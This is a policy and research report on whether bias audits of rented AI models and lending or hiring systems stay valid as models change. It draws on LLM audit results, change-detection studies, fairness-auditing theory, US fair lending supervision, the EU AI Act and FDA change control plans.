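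d = (average for elite founders − average for other founders) ÷ standard deviation

In September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave elite founders an average of 16,950 euros more than other founders. The standard deviation was about 36,000 euros, so the effect size (Cohen's d, the difference divided by the standard deviation) was 0.47. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect. If the amounts followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen elite founder would get more than a randomly chosen other founder about 63 per cent of the time.

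A year later, GPT-4.1 was the only one of the first four models that Facchini could still reach under its old name. Its d for elite education had fallen to 0.37. Facchini also tracked eight other effects, covering the founder's sex, origin and university country. A joint test of all nine effects found a change (p = 0.005). If nothing had changed, a difference at least this large would occur about once in 200 times.

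It is less clear which effects changed. Nine independent tests at the 5 per cent level have a 37 per cent chance of producing at least one false positive, so Facchini corrected for the number of tests. No single change remained statistically significant under the strictest version, which also accounted for the model's reactions to particular names. The advantage of French names over White American ones came closest, falling from a d of 0.30 to zero.

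When Facchini retested GPT-4.1 after five weeks, the d for elite education was 0.38, so the drop over the year was about ten times as large as the change over five weeks. But the advantage for women changed as much in five weeks as it had in a year. Further tests ruled out a change of 0.2 or more in five of the nine effects, including elite education. Those parts of the 2025 audit were still usable for an auditor who needed only a rough figure.

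The 2025 records also don't show which version answered each request, because Facchini did not log it and OpenAI's billing history no longer goes back that far. The prompts survive and are identical in both years, so a change in wording can't explain the result. But nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the company changed how it ran GPT-4.1 or replaced the model. After seeing the results from both Septembers, Facchini developed the theory that audits expire, so those results can't serve as an independent test of it.

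Elite education is not a protected characteristic, and an investor might have good commercial reasons to value it. Facchini chose this preference because it was large and common enough to track over time, and does not argue that it is unfair.

### What the successors did

The other three models from 2025 were no longer available. Google and Mistral had shut theirs down, and Together AI, which hosted DeepSeek's model, had withdrawn it from the service Facchini used. Facchini tested the three models' successors, along with OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows the preference for elite founders, with a refusal counted as zero euros.

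| Provider | d, original | d, successor | Gap in euros, original | Gap in euros, successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.37 | 0.34 | 12,966 | 24,987 |
| Google | 0.42 | 0.41 | 32,141 | 21,051 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | 0.77 | 31,421 | 75,055 |
| Mistral | 0.23 | 0.51 | 24,084 | 19,691 |

The nine effects, taken together, differed between the original model and its successor in all four pairs. When the elite education effect was tested alone, only DeepSeek's change remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons across all the pairs. Facchini tested the two OpenAI models on the same day but tested the other originals a year before their successors, so other changes during that year may have contributed to the differences in those pairs.

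The two measures can move in opposite directions. Mistral's gap in euros shrank by about a fifth, but its d more than doubled because the new model's investments varied much less in size.

When DeepSeek's model was updated, its bias toward elite founders shifted from how much it invested to whether it invested. The older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded about 30,400 euros more than other funded founders. The newer model funded elite founders 33 percentage points more often, but the gap in amounts among funded founders fell to about 9,400 euros. An audit that looked only at how much funded founders received would have reported a large improvement.

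### Bias in the same direction but of a different size

The direction of the bias hardly changed. On the original pitch, elite founders had an advantage in all 16 runs. Across the six pitches in October 2026, they had an advantage in 35 of 36 combinations of model and pitch, and it was statistically clear in 33.

That persistence doesn't help much when a rule has a numerical threshold. Suppose the law protected people without elite degrees and applied the four-fifths rule. By Facchini's figures, DeepSeek's older model funded about 62.3 per cent of elite founders and 55.5 per cent of the others, an impact ratio of 0.89, so it would pass. Its successor funded 90.7 and 57.2 per cent, a ratio of 0.63, and would fail.

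GPT-4.1 funded everyone in both years, so its impact ratio was exactly 1 even though it gave elite founders more money. Under a rule that capped d at 0.4 instead, GPT-4.1 would have failed in 2025 and passed in 2026. An auditor who knows that a family of models favours elite founders knows what to test for, but still has to test the current model to find out whether it complies.

For traits the law does protect, even the direction of a model's bias may not last. The reversal of racial bias that Gao and colleagues found in OpenAI's models after 2023 was temporary. GPT-4o-mini favoured typically Black names by 0.61 percentage points in 2024, but GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap in 2026. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) compared bias in characters invented by five generations of OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5. It found no steady improvement, and bias often rebounded in the later versions.

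Part of the difference may arise because developers have strong reasons to correct their models for race and sex bias, but few to correct them for bias toward prestigious universities. In Facchini's data, women had an advantage in all 16 runs, but the size of that advantage (d) varied widely, rising from 0.19 to 0.54 between DeepSeek's two models.

### What providers promise

Facchini also examined 43 passages in the documentation, policies and contracts of six companies, as they stood on 29 October 2026. The table covers models on general release.

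| Company | Stated notice before retiring a model | Notice for a model in the 2025 audit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | None of its models was in that audit |
| Together AI (host of DeepSeek) | 2 to 3 weeks | Gave only a removal date |
| Google | None stated | About 3.5 months |

OpenAI and Mistral therefore gave half the notice they had promised. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason when it announced on 14 October 2026 that it would shut GPT-4.1 down in January. None of the contracts guarantees that a model will stay the same or promises notice of changes to it. The notice periods are in documentation that the companies can edit at any time. Facchini did not see large customers' private contracts, which may offer more.

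Changes to a model that keeps its name get less attention. OpenAI says in its documentation that it reconfigures its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output. Anthropic promises not to change a fixed version of a model, but the promise doesn't cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. On 8 October 2026 Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced this in a changelog, which an employer would have had to read to find out.

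### Detecting a change from outside

Outsiders can detect many of these changes cheaply. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 model services run by ten providers. They recorded the probabilities each model gave to the possible first words of its reply. These probabilities fluctuate slightly, but a lasting shift suggests that the model or the system running it has changed.

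They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. If changes came at random at that rate, about 58 per cent of services would change at least once between two yearly audits. But the rate varied widely by provider, and none of OpenAI's 19 services showed a change. The OpenAI finding doesn't contradict Facchini's result for GPT-4.1, because the monitoring had ended by December 2025 and covered at most the first few months of Facchini's year.

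All but three of the suspected changes affected open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download. If another company runs such a model for an employer, that company can still change it, even though the employer might expect it to stay the same.

The 2025 method works only with services that reveal the probabilities. The method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) needs only the model's answers. It uses prompts for which two words are almost equally likely to begin the answer, because even a slight change to the model makes one of them more likely. The researchers monitored 53 services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One change matched a public notice from Together AI that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. Hourly monitoring would cost about 50 cents per service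 per year.

Neither method shows what changed or whether the change affected bias. A provider could also recognise the test prompts and keep its answers to them constant, although getting caught could damage its reputation.

### Which updates preserve fairness

Computer scientists have studied a harder version of the problem, in which a company deliberately changes its model after passing an audit. Suppose group B contains 100 types of applicant, all equally common. The auditor tests a lender's model on 50 of them, and it approves 25. The auditor estimates that the model approves 50 per cent of group B, the same as for group A, and reports no gap.

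The lender then adopts a model that gives the same 50 answers but different answers for the other types. The new model could approve as few as 25 per cent of group B or as many as 75 per cent without contradicting anything in the auditor's file.

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, call an audit manipulation-proof if every possible model consistent with the lender's answers has nearly the same gap between groups. The lender then can't change the gap much after the audit without changing some of those answers. The number of questions the auditor must ask depends on which models are possible. If the lender's model could give any pattern of answers, the auditor would have to ask about roughly half of all applicant types to guarantee the gap to within 25 percentage points. A small random sample would be enough to estimate the current model's gap with the same precision.

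Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, object that this guarantee leaves the company almost no room to improve its model, because fixing so many answers nearly fixes the whole model. This is fair for flexible models, but Yan and Zhang require only that the remaining models share the same gap. For example, if every model a lender could use approved half of each group, the auditor would not need to ask any questions, and the lender could switch models freely.

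Ajarra and Basu ask instead which updates would preserve the property the auditor measured. The company tells the auditor what kind of model it wants to adopt, and the auditor uses a sample of the current model's decisions to look for suitable candidates. For example, a lender's current model has a 10-point gap in approval rates, and the lender is considering replacements with gaps of 4, 9, 11 and 18 points. If the auditor accepts a difference of up to 2 points from the current gap, the models with gaps of 9 and 11 points qualify.

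- Under weak auditability, the auditor can reliably find one suitable replacement, such as the model with a gap of 9.
- Under strong auditability, the auditor can reliably find all the suitable replacements and no others, here the models with gaps of 9 and 11.

They prove that weak and strong auditing are both possible for any finite list of candidate models, although strong auditing needs more data. For an infinite class, even weak auditing is possible only if there is a limit to how many different ways its models can treat the two groups. They call their measure of this variety the SP dimension, after statistical parity, which means equal approval rates. If the models can produce every possible pattern of decisions, no amount of data is enough.

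The guarantees require a lot of data. If the formula for weak auditing is applied as written, an auditor would need about 86,000 decisions to estimate the gap to within 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence for 1,000 candidate models, and about 136,000 for a million. These are worst-case figures. In experiments with 1,000 decisions, the error in the estimated gap was about 2.3 percentage points on a set of criminal justice records and 0.8 on a set of school records.

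A regulator would need to adapt this approach. In the example, the auditor rejects the fairest of the four, a replacement with a 4-point gap, because it doesn't preserve the 10-point gap. The results also assume that the same kinds of people keep applying. And the company has to tell the auditor what it plans to adopt, but an employer that rents its model can't do that because the provider makes the choice.

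### Does a yearly audit suffice?

The argument for a yearly audit, such as the one Local Law 144 requires, is roughly this:

1. An audit measures a system's bias accurately on the day.
2. The system stays the same until the next audit, or changes too little to affect the result.
3. If it does change substantially, the deployer finds out and orders a new audit.
4. A yearly audit is therefore enough.

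Even an unchanged model can produce different results. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) varied numerical settings, such as arithmetic precision, on the computers running a model. For a small neural network, the milder variations changed at most 31 decisions per data set, and the stronger ones changed between 8 and 860. Some audit verdicts also changed, so a result just above a legal threshold is weak evidence of compliance even on the day of the test.

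Whether the system stays the same depends mostly on who controls it. If an employer had audited Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in September 2025, its audit would still have been less than a year old in August 2026, two months after Google shut the model down. The employer would have noticed the shutdown, but it would be much less likely to notice a change to a model that kept its name. The third premise therefore fails for most rented models unless someone monitors them.

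Yearly audits are easier to defend on practical grounds. Employers can budget for a fixed date, and an inspector can check whether they met it. A full audit after every technical change would be expensive, and many changes probably have little effect on bias. A sensible compromise would be to keep the yearly audit and monitor the model cheaply in between. If monitoring detected a change, a short bias test would follow, then a full audit if the results had changed.

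Facchini would go further and tie new audits to changes in the model instead of a fixed interval. Providers would have to announce changes and state in every response which version produced it. Deployers would keep their exact prompts and test the decision as well as the amount. Version labels would expose a replacement such as Google's. They would not have helped with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, whose d for elite education rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks while its label stayed the same. (Facchini repeated the test only once, so this could be ordinary variation.)

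Facchini also proposes auditing successive models from the same provider together, since some biases persist from one to the next. This could show which biases to expect, but not whether the latest model meets a threshold.

### Models that the deployer runs itself

Facchini's theory does not cover models that a deployer runs on its own computers. A bank that built its own scorecard, or an employer that runs a downloaded open-weight model, decides when to change the model. If the deployer keeps the audited version and its settings, the audit still describes the model in use, although changes in the applicant pool can make the results out of date.

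Retraining can do harm even when an organisation controls the model. Training usually starts from random numbers. When *Same Model, Different People* retrained its neural network and changed only those numbers, between 3.4 and 8 per cent of decisions changed, depending on the data set. The figure for mortgage records was 3.6 per cent. The choice of data also matters. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) cites research in which retraining on all past data produced different patterns of fairness from retraining on only the latest batch.

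A deployer can test each new version before using it, which takes little effort for anyone who controls the model. But frequent testing produces false alarms. An employer that tested an unchanged model every month at the 5 per cent level would have about a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* points to statistical methods that control this risk across repeated tests.

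## Supervision, standards and rules that plan for change

A yearly audit applies the same test on a fixed date, even if the model or the applicants have changed since the last one. A legislature could instead set a standard and have inspectors apply it. It could also write rules that specify what a company must do when its system changes.

### When a rule is worth writing

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treats the choice between rules and standards largely as a question of cost. A rule usually costs more to write, and a standard costs more to apply, because firms and then courts have to work out what it requires. Firms are also more likely to follow a rule, because it costs them less to find out what it requires. Rules therefore suit situations that come up often and in much the same form.

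Suppose that a rule costs 2 million dollars to write and 50 dollars to apply to each case, while a standard costs 200,000 dollars to write and 500 to apply. For n cases, the rule is cheaper if

2,000,000 + 50n < 200,000 + 500n

which means more than 4,000 cases. If the technology changes so fast that lawmakers have to write a new rule every two years, while the standard can stay as it is, the rule needs thousands of cases in every two-year period to be worth its cost.

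A large lender makes huge numbers of similar loan decisions, which is a reason for the lender to make them by rule. An oversight rule about fair models applies to the models, which are far fewer, differ from one lender to the next and change every few years. It may go out of date before it reaches 4,000 cases.

By contrast, a lender must send an adverse action notice every time it refuses someone, and a missing notice is the same failure whatever model the lender used. The cost argument therefore supports a fixed rule for notices and a standard for deciding whether a lender looked hard enough for a less discriminatory model.

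Kaplow also distinguishes how detailed a law is from when its content is decided. A rule can be complex and still let a firm know in advance what it has to do. For example, it can require a new test whenever a lender retrains its model, or whenever actual defaults exceed predictions by a stated amount.

### What examinations changed in fair lending

American regulators have supervised lenders for decades, inspecting them routinely whether or not anyone has complained. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 people who test lending models for discrimination or oversee those who do, including engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists. Financial regulators can send examiners to a lender without suspecting wrongdoing, ask how it tests its models and direct it to correct weaknesses. In hiring, by contrast, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission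 acts almost entirely on complaints, so an employer may never hear from it.

Everyone interviewed at a lender covered by these laws described a dedicated fair lending team. The teams typically rate each model by how directly it affects customers. They check its variables for protected characteristics and obvious proxies, and some keep green, yellow and red lists of what modellers may use. They also test the riskiest models, such as those that approve or price loans, for unequal outcomes.

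Regulators' examinations drove the search for less discriminatory models much more than lawsuits did. One bank's lawyer said the bank ran and documented these searches mainly to avoid an unpleasant examination. An outside specialist said, "They do it because they're afraid of regulation."

Examiners' expectations also determined what lenders didn't test. Most tested for gaps by race and sex but not by the other protected characteristics, because regulators seemed satisfied with that. Lenders' practices converged where regulators had been specific. Most lenders estimate race from surnames and addresses by the same method, which spread after the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a paper on it.

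An interview study can show what people in these jobs believe influences their employers, but not how much fairer the loans became. The sample included nobody from small lenders or state regulators, and the researchers found participants partly through their own contacts. Participants may also have described their firms too favourably or overstated the importance of their own work. Companies not covered by these laws seldom had such teams, which supports the participants' account, but those companies differ from banks in many other ways. In Elicitation's *(Un)supervised*, one researcher accepts that nobody knows what lending would have looked like under a different kind of regulation.

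### How lenders search for a fairer model

The teams' methods varied widely. When a model showed a gap between groups, most lenders used drop-one analysis, in which they remove one variable, retrain the model and check the gap, then put the variable back and repeat with the next.

This method fails when variables carry overlapping information. Suppose a model uses an applicant's postcode and nearest bank branch, and either one reveals which district the applicant lives in. If the analyst removes only one, the retrained model gets the same information from the other. Neither test narrows the gap much, so the analyst may conclude that no better model exists, although removing both variables might have produced one. With 30 variables, a drop-one search tries only 30 alternatives and never removes two variables together.

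A few lenders did much more, building thousands of candidate models with different variables and settings, then picking the one with the smallest gap among those that performed within 1 to 2 per cent of the best. One engineer's legal department accepted this because the lender used data on race and sex only to measure finished models, never as an input. Lawyers at other firms worried that any use of such data in development would count as disparate treatment. Some firms withheld test results from their modellers, who learned that they had to change something but not what was wrong.

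Lenders also disagreed about how much performance they should give up for a smaller gap. They often measure performance with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest difference at any score between the share of defaulters and the share of good payers who score below it. If 60 per cent of defaulters and 10 per cent of good payers score below 600, the statistic is at least 0.5. One specialist described modellers who had a model at 0.5 and would not consider a fairer one at 0.49.

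That is a loss of 2 per cent. Yet according to the same specialist, firms may let drift reduce a model's performance by 2.5 or even 5 per cent before they retrain it. If a loss of that size from drift is harmless, it is hard to see why it makes a fairer model unworkable. A lender could reply that drift will also affect the fairer model, so the losses add up, and that waiting to retrain at least saves money. These points justify accepting a somewhat smaller loss for fairness than for drift, but they do not justify accepting none, which was the position of several companies.

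The fair lending team usually only gave advice, and executives decided whether a smaller gap was worth the cost. As a result, much of the team's work went into documents that justified a gap to examiners. One engineer saw a large difference between wanting to show that the firm had searched and wanting to find something.

### Would a number help?

Several participants wanted regulators to specify how much performance a lender must be willing to lose. One engineer said the job would be easier if the Bureau provided "prescriptive guidance" with a number in it. Fair lending teams constantly argued with modellers over this question, and a number would have given them a standard to cite.

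However, vague requirements gave the firms that built thousands of models the freedom to do so. If regulators had approved a list of methods ten years ago, drop-one analysis would probably have been on it, and a lender that tried something better would have taken a legal risk. The same vagueness let another bank skip statistical tests for many of its models because it thought ordinary credit data needed no further justification.

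If regulators required lenders to accept a performance loss of up to 1 per cent for a meaningfully smaller gap, lenders that accept no loss would have to improve, but those that accept 2 per cent might cut back to 1. Regulators would also have to specify how to measure performance, because lenders variously use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, other measures of ranking, plain accuracy and forecast losses in dollars, and 1 per cent means something different in each. A number works better as a minimum, with examiners still free to ask why a lender stopped there. The method for estimating race shows that regulators can establish a common tool without prescribing the whole process.

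### The EU AI Act's rules on change

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight for systems it classifies as high-risk, including those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Before putting such a system on the market, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets these requirements. Providers of hiring and credit systems do this check themselves.

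The Act deals with drift through monitoring after sale. A provider must keep collecting and analysing performance data to check that the system still meets the requirements. In the recession example, nobody altered the scorecard, but a provider that compared predicted with actual defaults should have noticed the change. This duty is mostly a standard, because providers design their own monitoring plans. The Act originally required the European Commission to impose a common template. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) made the template voluntary and gave the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish it.

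A change to the system itself is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The modified system counts as new and needs another conformity assessment. An employer that makes such a change becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

Under the Act, if a system keeps learning while in use, changes that the provider determined and documented at the start are not substantial modifications. The banks in the European Central Bank's workshops didn't let their models learn in use, but the Act's definition of a substantial modification also excludes planned changes, so a bank could probably plan for yearly retraining in the same way.

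Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, tests these definitions on a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. (The paper belongs to a series supported by Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, among others.) Suppose the retailer starts using the tool to choose staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses video. That is probably a substantial modification. Four smaller changes are harder to classify:

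- The retailer uses the tool for every job it advertises.
- It retrains the tool on the latest 12 months of applications, which may shift results between groups.
- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the language model inside the tool with a newer version, and accuracy changes significantly.

The answer depends largely on what the vendor wrote in its initial assessment. If the vendor assessed the tool for all jobs and a wide range of settings, the plan covers the first and third changes. Vendors therefore have a reason to define the assessment broadly. A broad assessment requires the vendor to show that the tool complies under every setting it allows, which is expensive. But a careless vendor could claim compliance without doing that work, and nobody outside the company would necessarily check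 before the tool went on sale.

Small updates can also add up. If each of ten updates lowers a tool's impact ratio by 0.01, none looks substantial, but together they take it from 0.85 to 0.75. Schnurr suggests that regulators consider checking periodically whether a series of minor updates amounts to a major one, but warns that this would add to companies' costs. A cheaper safeguard would be to compare every update with the version the provider originally assessed, so that the limit doesn't move with each release.

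### The delay to December 2027

These duties don't yet apply to credit and hiring systems. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation moved the date to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says companies should not count on another extension, because the new date doesn't depend on when the standards appear. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments only postponed the problem.

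Systems already on the market before the new date are exempt until someone significantly changes their design. The exemption covers the type and model, not just the copies already sold. A vendor that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could still sell it to new employers in 2030 without meeting the requirements, provided that the design stays the same. (Public authorities' systems have to comply eventually even if nobody changes them.)

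This exemption rewards companies for leaving old systems alone. If a lender's scorecard becomes less accurate as its applicants change, redesigning it could bring it under the full set of duties, but continuing to use it would not. It is also unclear whether retraining the same kind of model on newer records counts as a change of design. Companies can fairly claim some protection for products they built before the rules applied, but a time-limited exemption would have provided that without favoring the oldest systems indefinitely.

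### Change control plans for medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a more exact version of the same idea. Medical software that needs the agency's authorisation may need it again after a significant change, which discourages companies from improving a model. In December 2022 Congress confirmed that the agency could approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The FDA's final guidance from December 2024 explains how these plans work for AI.

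For example, software that flags possible strokes on brain scans might detect 90 per cent of strokes, and its maker might want to retrain it later to reduce false alarms.

1. The company describes the changes it intends to make. They should be few and specific, and must keep the software within its intended use. Retraining on scans from new types of scanner might qualify, but learning to diagnose tumours would not.
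2. It writes a protocol for making them. This covers where the new data will come from, how the company will retrain and test the model, what results the new version must achieve, and how the company will release it and inform users. For example, the new version might have to detect at least 90 per cent of strokes on a set of scans that the developers have not used in training.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change, including how several changes might interact.
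4. The FDA reviews the plan together with the software and may ask for changes before authorising both.
5. When the company later retrains the model, it follows the protocol. If the new version passes, the company can release it without another application, and keeps a record of the results.
6. If the version fails, the company can't release it under the plan. A significant change that the plan doesn't cover needs a new application.

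The main difference from the EU's rules for credit and hiring is the fourth step, in which the FDA reads the plan for changes to a medical device before anyone relies on it. A European provider of a hiring tool approves its own plan. The FDA also asks for the plan to list specific changes and how each will be tested, while a change can fall outside the EU's definition of a "substantial modification" because the provider foresaw it.

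A lender's plan could follow the same steps. It might allow the lender to retrain the model each year on the latest three years of records, using the same variables, and to change the cut-off whenever the break-even score moves. Each new version would have to rank borrowers about as well as the original, predict default accurately for each group, and keep the impact ratio from falling by more than 0.02.

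Such a plan would cause problems in the recession example, where the break-even score rose from 559 to 579. If raising the cut-off to match reduced approval rates from 80 to 74 per cent for group A and from 66 to 55 per cent for group B, the impact ratio would fall from 0.83 to 0.74, and the plan would forbid the change. The lender would have to keep making loans that lose money or ask the regulator for permission, which might take months. Lawmakers and lenders can foresee that recessions will happen, though not when, so a better plan would state in advance what happens when the tests conflict. For example, it could let the lender raise the cut-off for six months while it searches for a model with a smaller gap.

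Such plans are harder to use in lending and hiring than in medicine, for two reasons. A hospital can often establish within days whether a patient had a stroke, but a lender learns outcomes late or not at all. And an employer that rents a language model doesn't control its updates, so the employer's plan could only require a new test after each change the employer detects, much like the re-audits Facchini proposes.

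Even a good plan covers only one system. Schnurr gives the example of a hospital where one program estimates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to set alarms on the ward. An approved update improves the first program but slightly changes what its estimates mean, so the alarms become less reliable even though the second program hasn't changed. The same could happen when a credit bureau revises its score and a bank keeps its old cut-off.

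### Political will and discretion

Supervision depends on the government's willingness to do it. Before the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau changed Regulation B, it announced in a memo that it would no longer pursue bias on statistical evidence alone. Black and colleagues note that this essentially ended its reviews for disparate impact. Changing the regulation took longer because the Bureau first had to propose a new rule and take comments.

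A hostile government can remove fixed rules too, but doing so takes longer than weakening supervision. Congress could give supervision similar protection by requiring, for instance, an examination of every large lender every two years, although it could not easily dictate how thorough the examinations are. State regulators can take over some of the work, but Elicitation describes the states trying to do so as stretched thin. SR 26-2, the voluntary guidance on model risk, shows how far supervisors can now use their discretion to reduce oversight.

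Discretion also lets regulators get too close to the firms they inspect, which economists call capture, and treat similar firms differently. The interviews suggest a mild form of this. Once regulators seemed comfortable with the older methods, some compliance teams resisted better ones, because persuading a regulator to accept a change took effort and could attract more scrutiny. Examinations are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether two lenders with the same gap got the same treatment.

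Confidentiality makes lenders more candid with examiners, because rivals and claimants won't read what they disclose. But it also keeps other firms from learning what a standard requires, which they can usually do when courts apply one and publish their reasons. Regulators could provide much of the same guidance by publishing anonymous summaries of the searches that examiners accepted and rejected. A lender unwilling to accept any loss of performance would then know whether examiners considered that reasonable.

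### Missing data on protected groups

An examiner or a monitoring plan can track a gap between groups only if someone measures it. Outside mortgages, American lenders mostly rely on estimates of borrowers' race, and they have no similar method for characteristics such as disability. Black and colleagues found that the accepted method of estimating race has given lenders a reason not to collect better data, even where the law allows it.

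The EU has partly addressed this problem. Providers of high-risk systems could already use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias, and the EU's 2026 amendment extends this permission to deployers. They may use such data only where it is strictly necessary and other data would not work. They must not share the data with other parties, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. These conditions protect people from misuse of their data, but they suit a single correction better than continuous monitoring. A bank that checks for bias again a year later may have to collect the data again, and an independent auditor may be unable to see it.

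### What an individual can enforce

Fixed rules give people grounds to sue. A borrower who receives no reasons for a decision can show a court when they applied and that no notice came. But if the lender tested its model badly, the borrower usually won't know, and can't make a regulator examine the lender.

In the interviews, lenders worried more about examiners than about lawsuits, but the interviews describe a period when examinations were frequent. If federal examiners no longer look for disparate impact, private claims may be the main legal risk that remains, and lenders may start to take them more seriously. Lawsuits also helped stop Robodebt after officials had failed for years to do so.

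Lawmakers could combine fixed duties to each applicant, such as giving reasons and a chance to correct the facts, with supervision of the model as a whole. The law could also let applicants enforce a published change plan. If a lender committed in its plan to retesting the model after every retraining and then failed to do so, a court could find a breach without deciding whether the model was fair.
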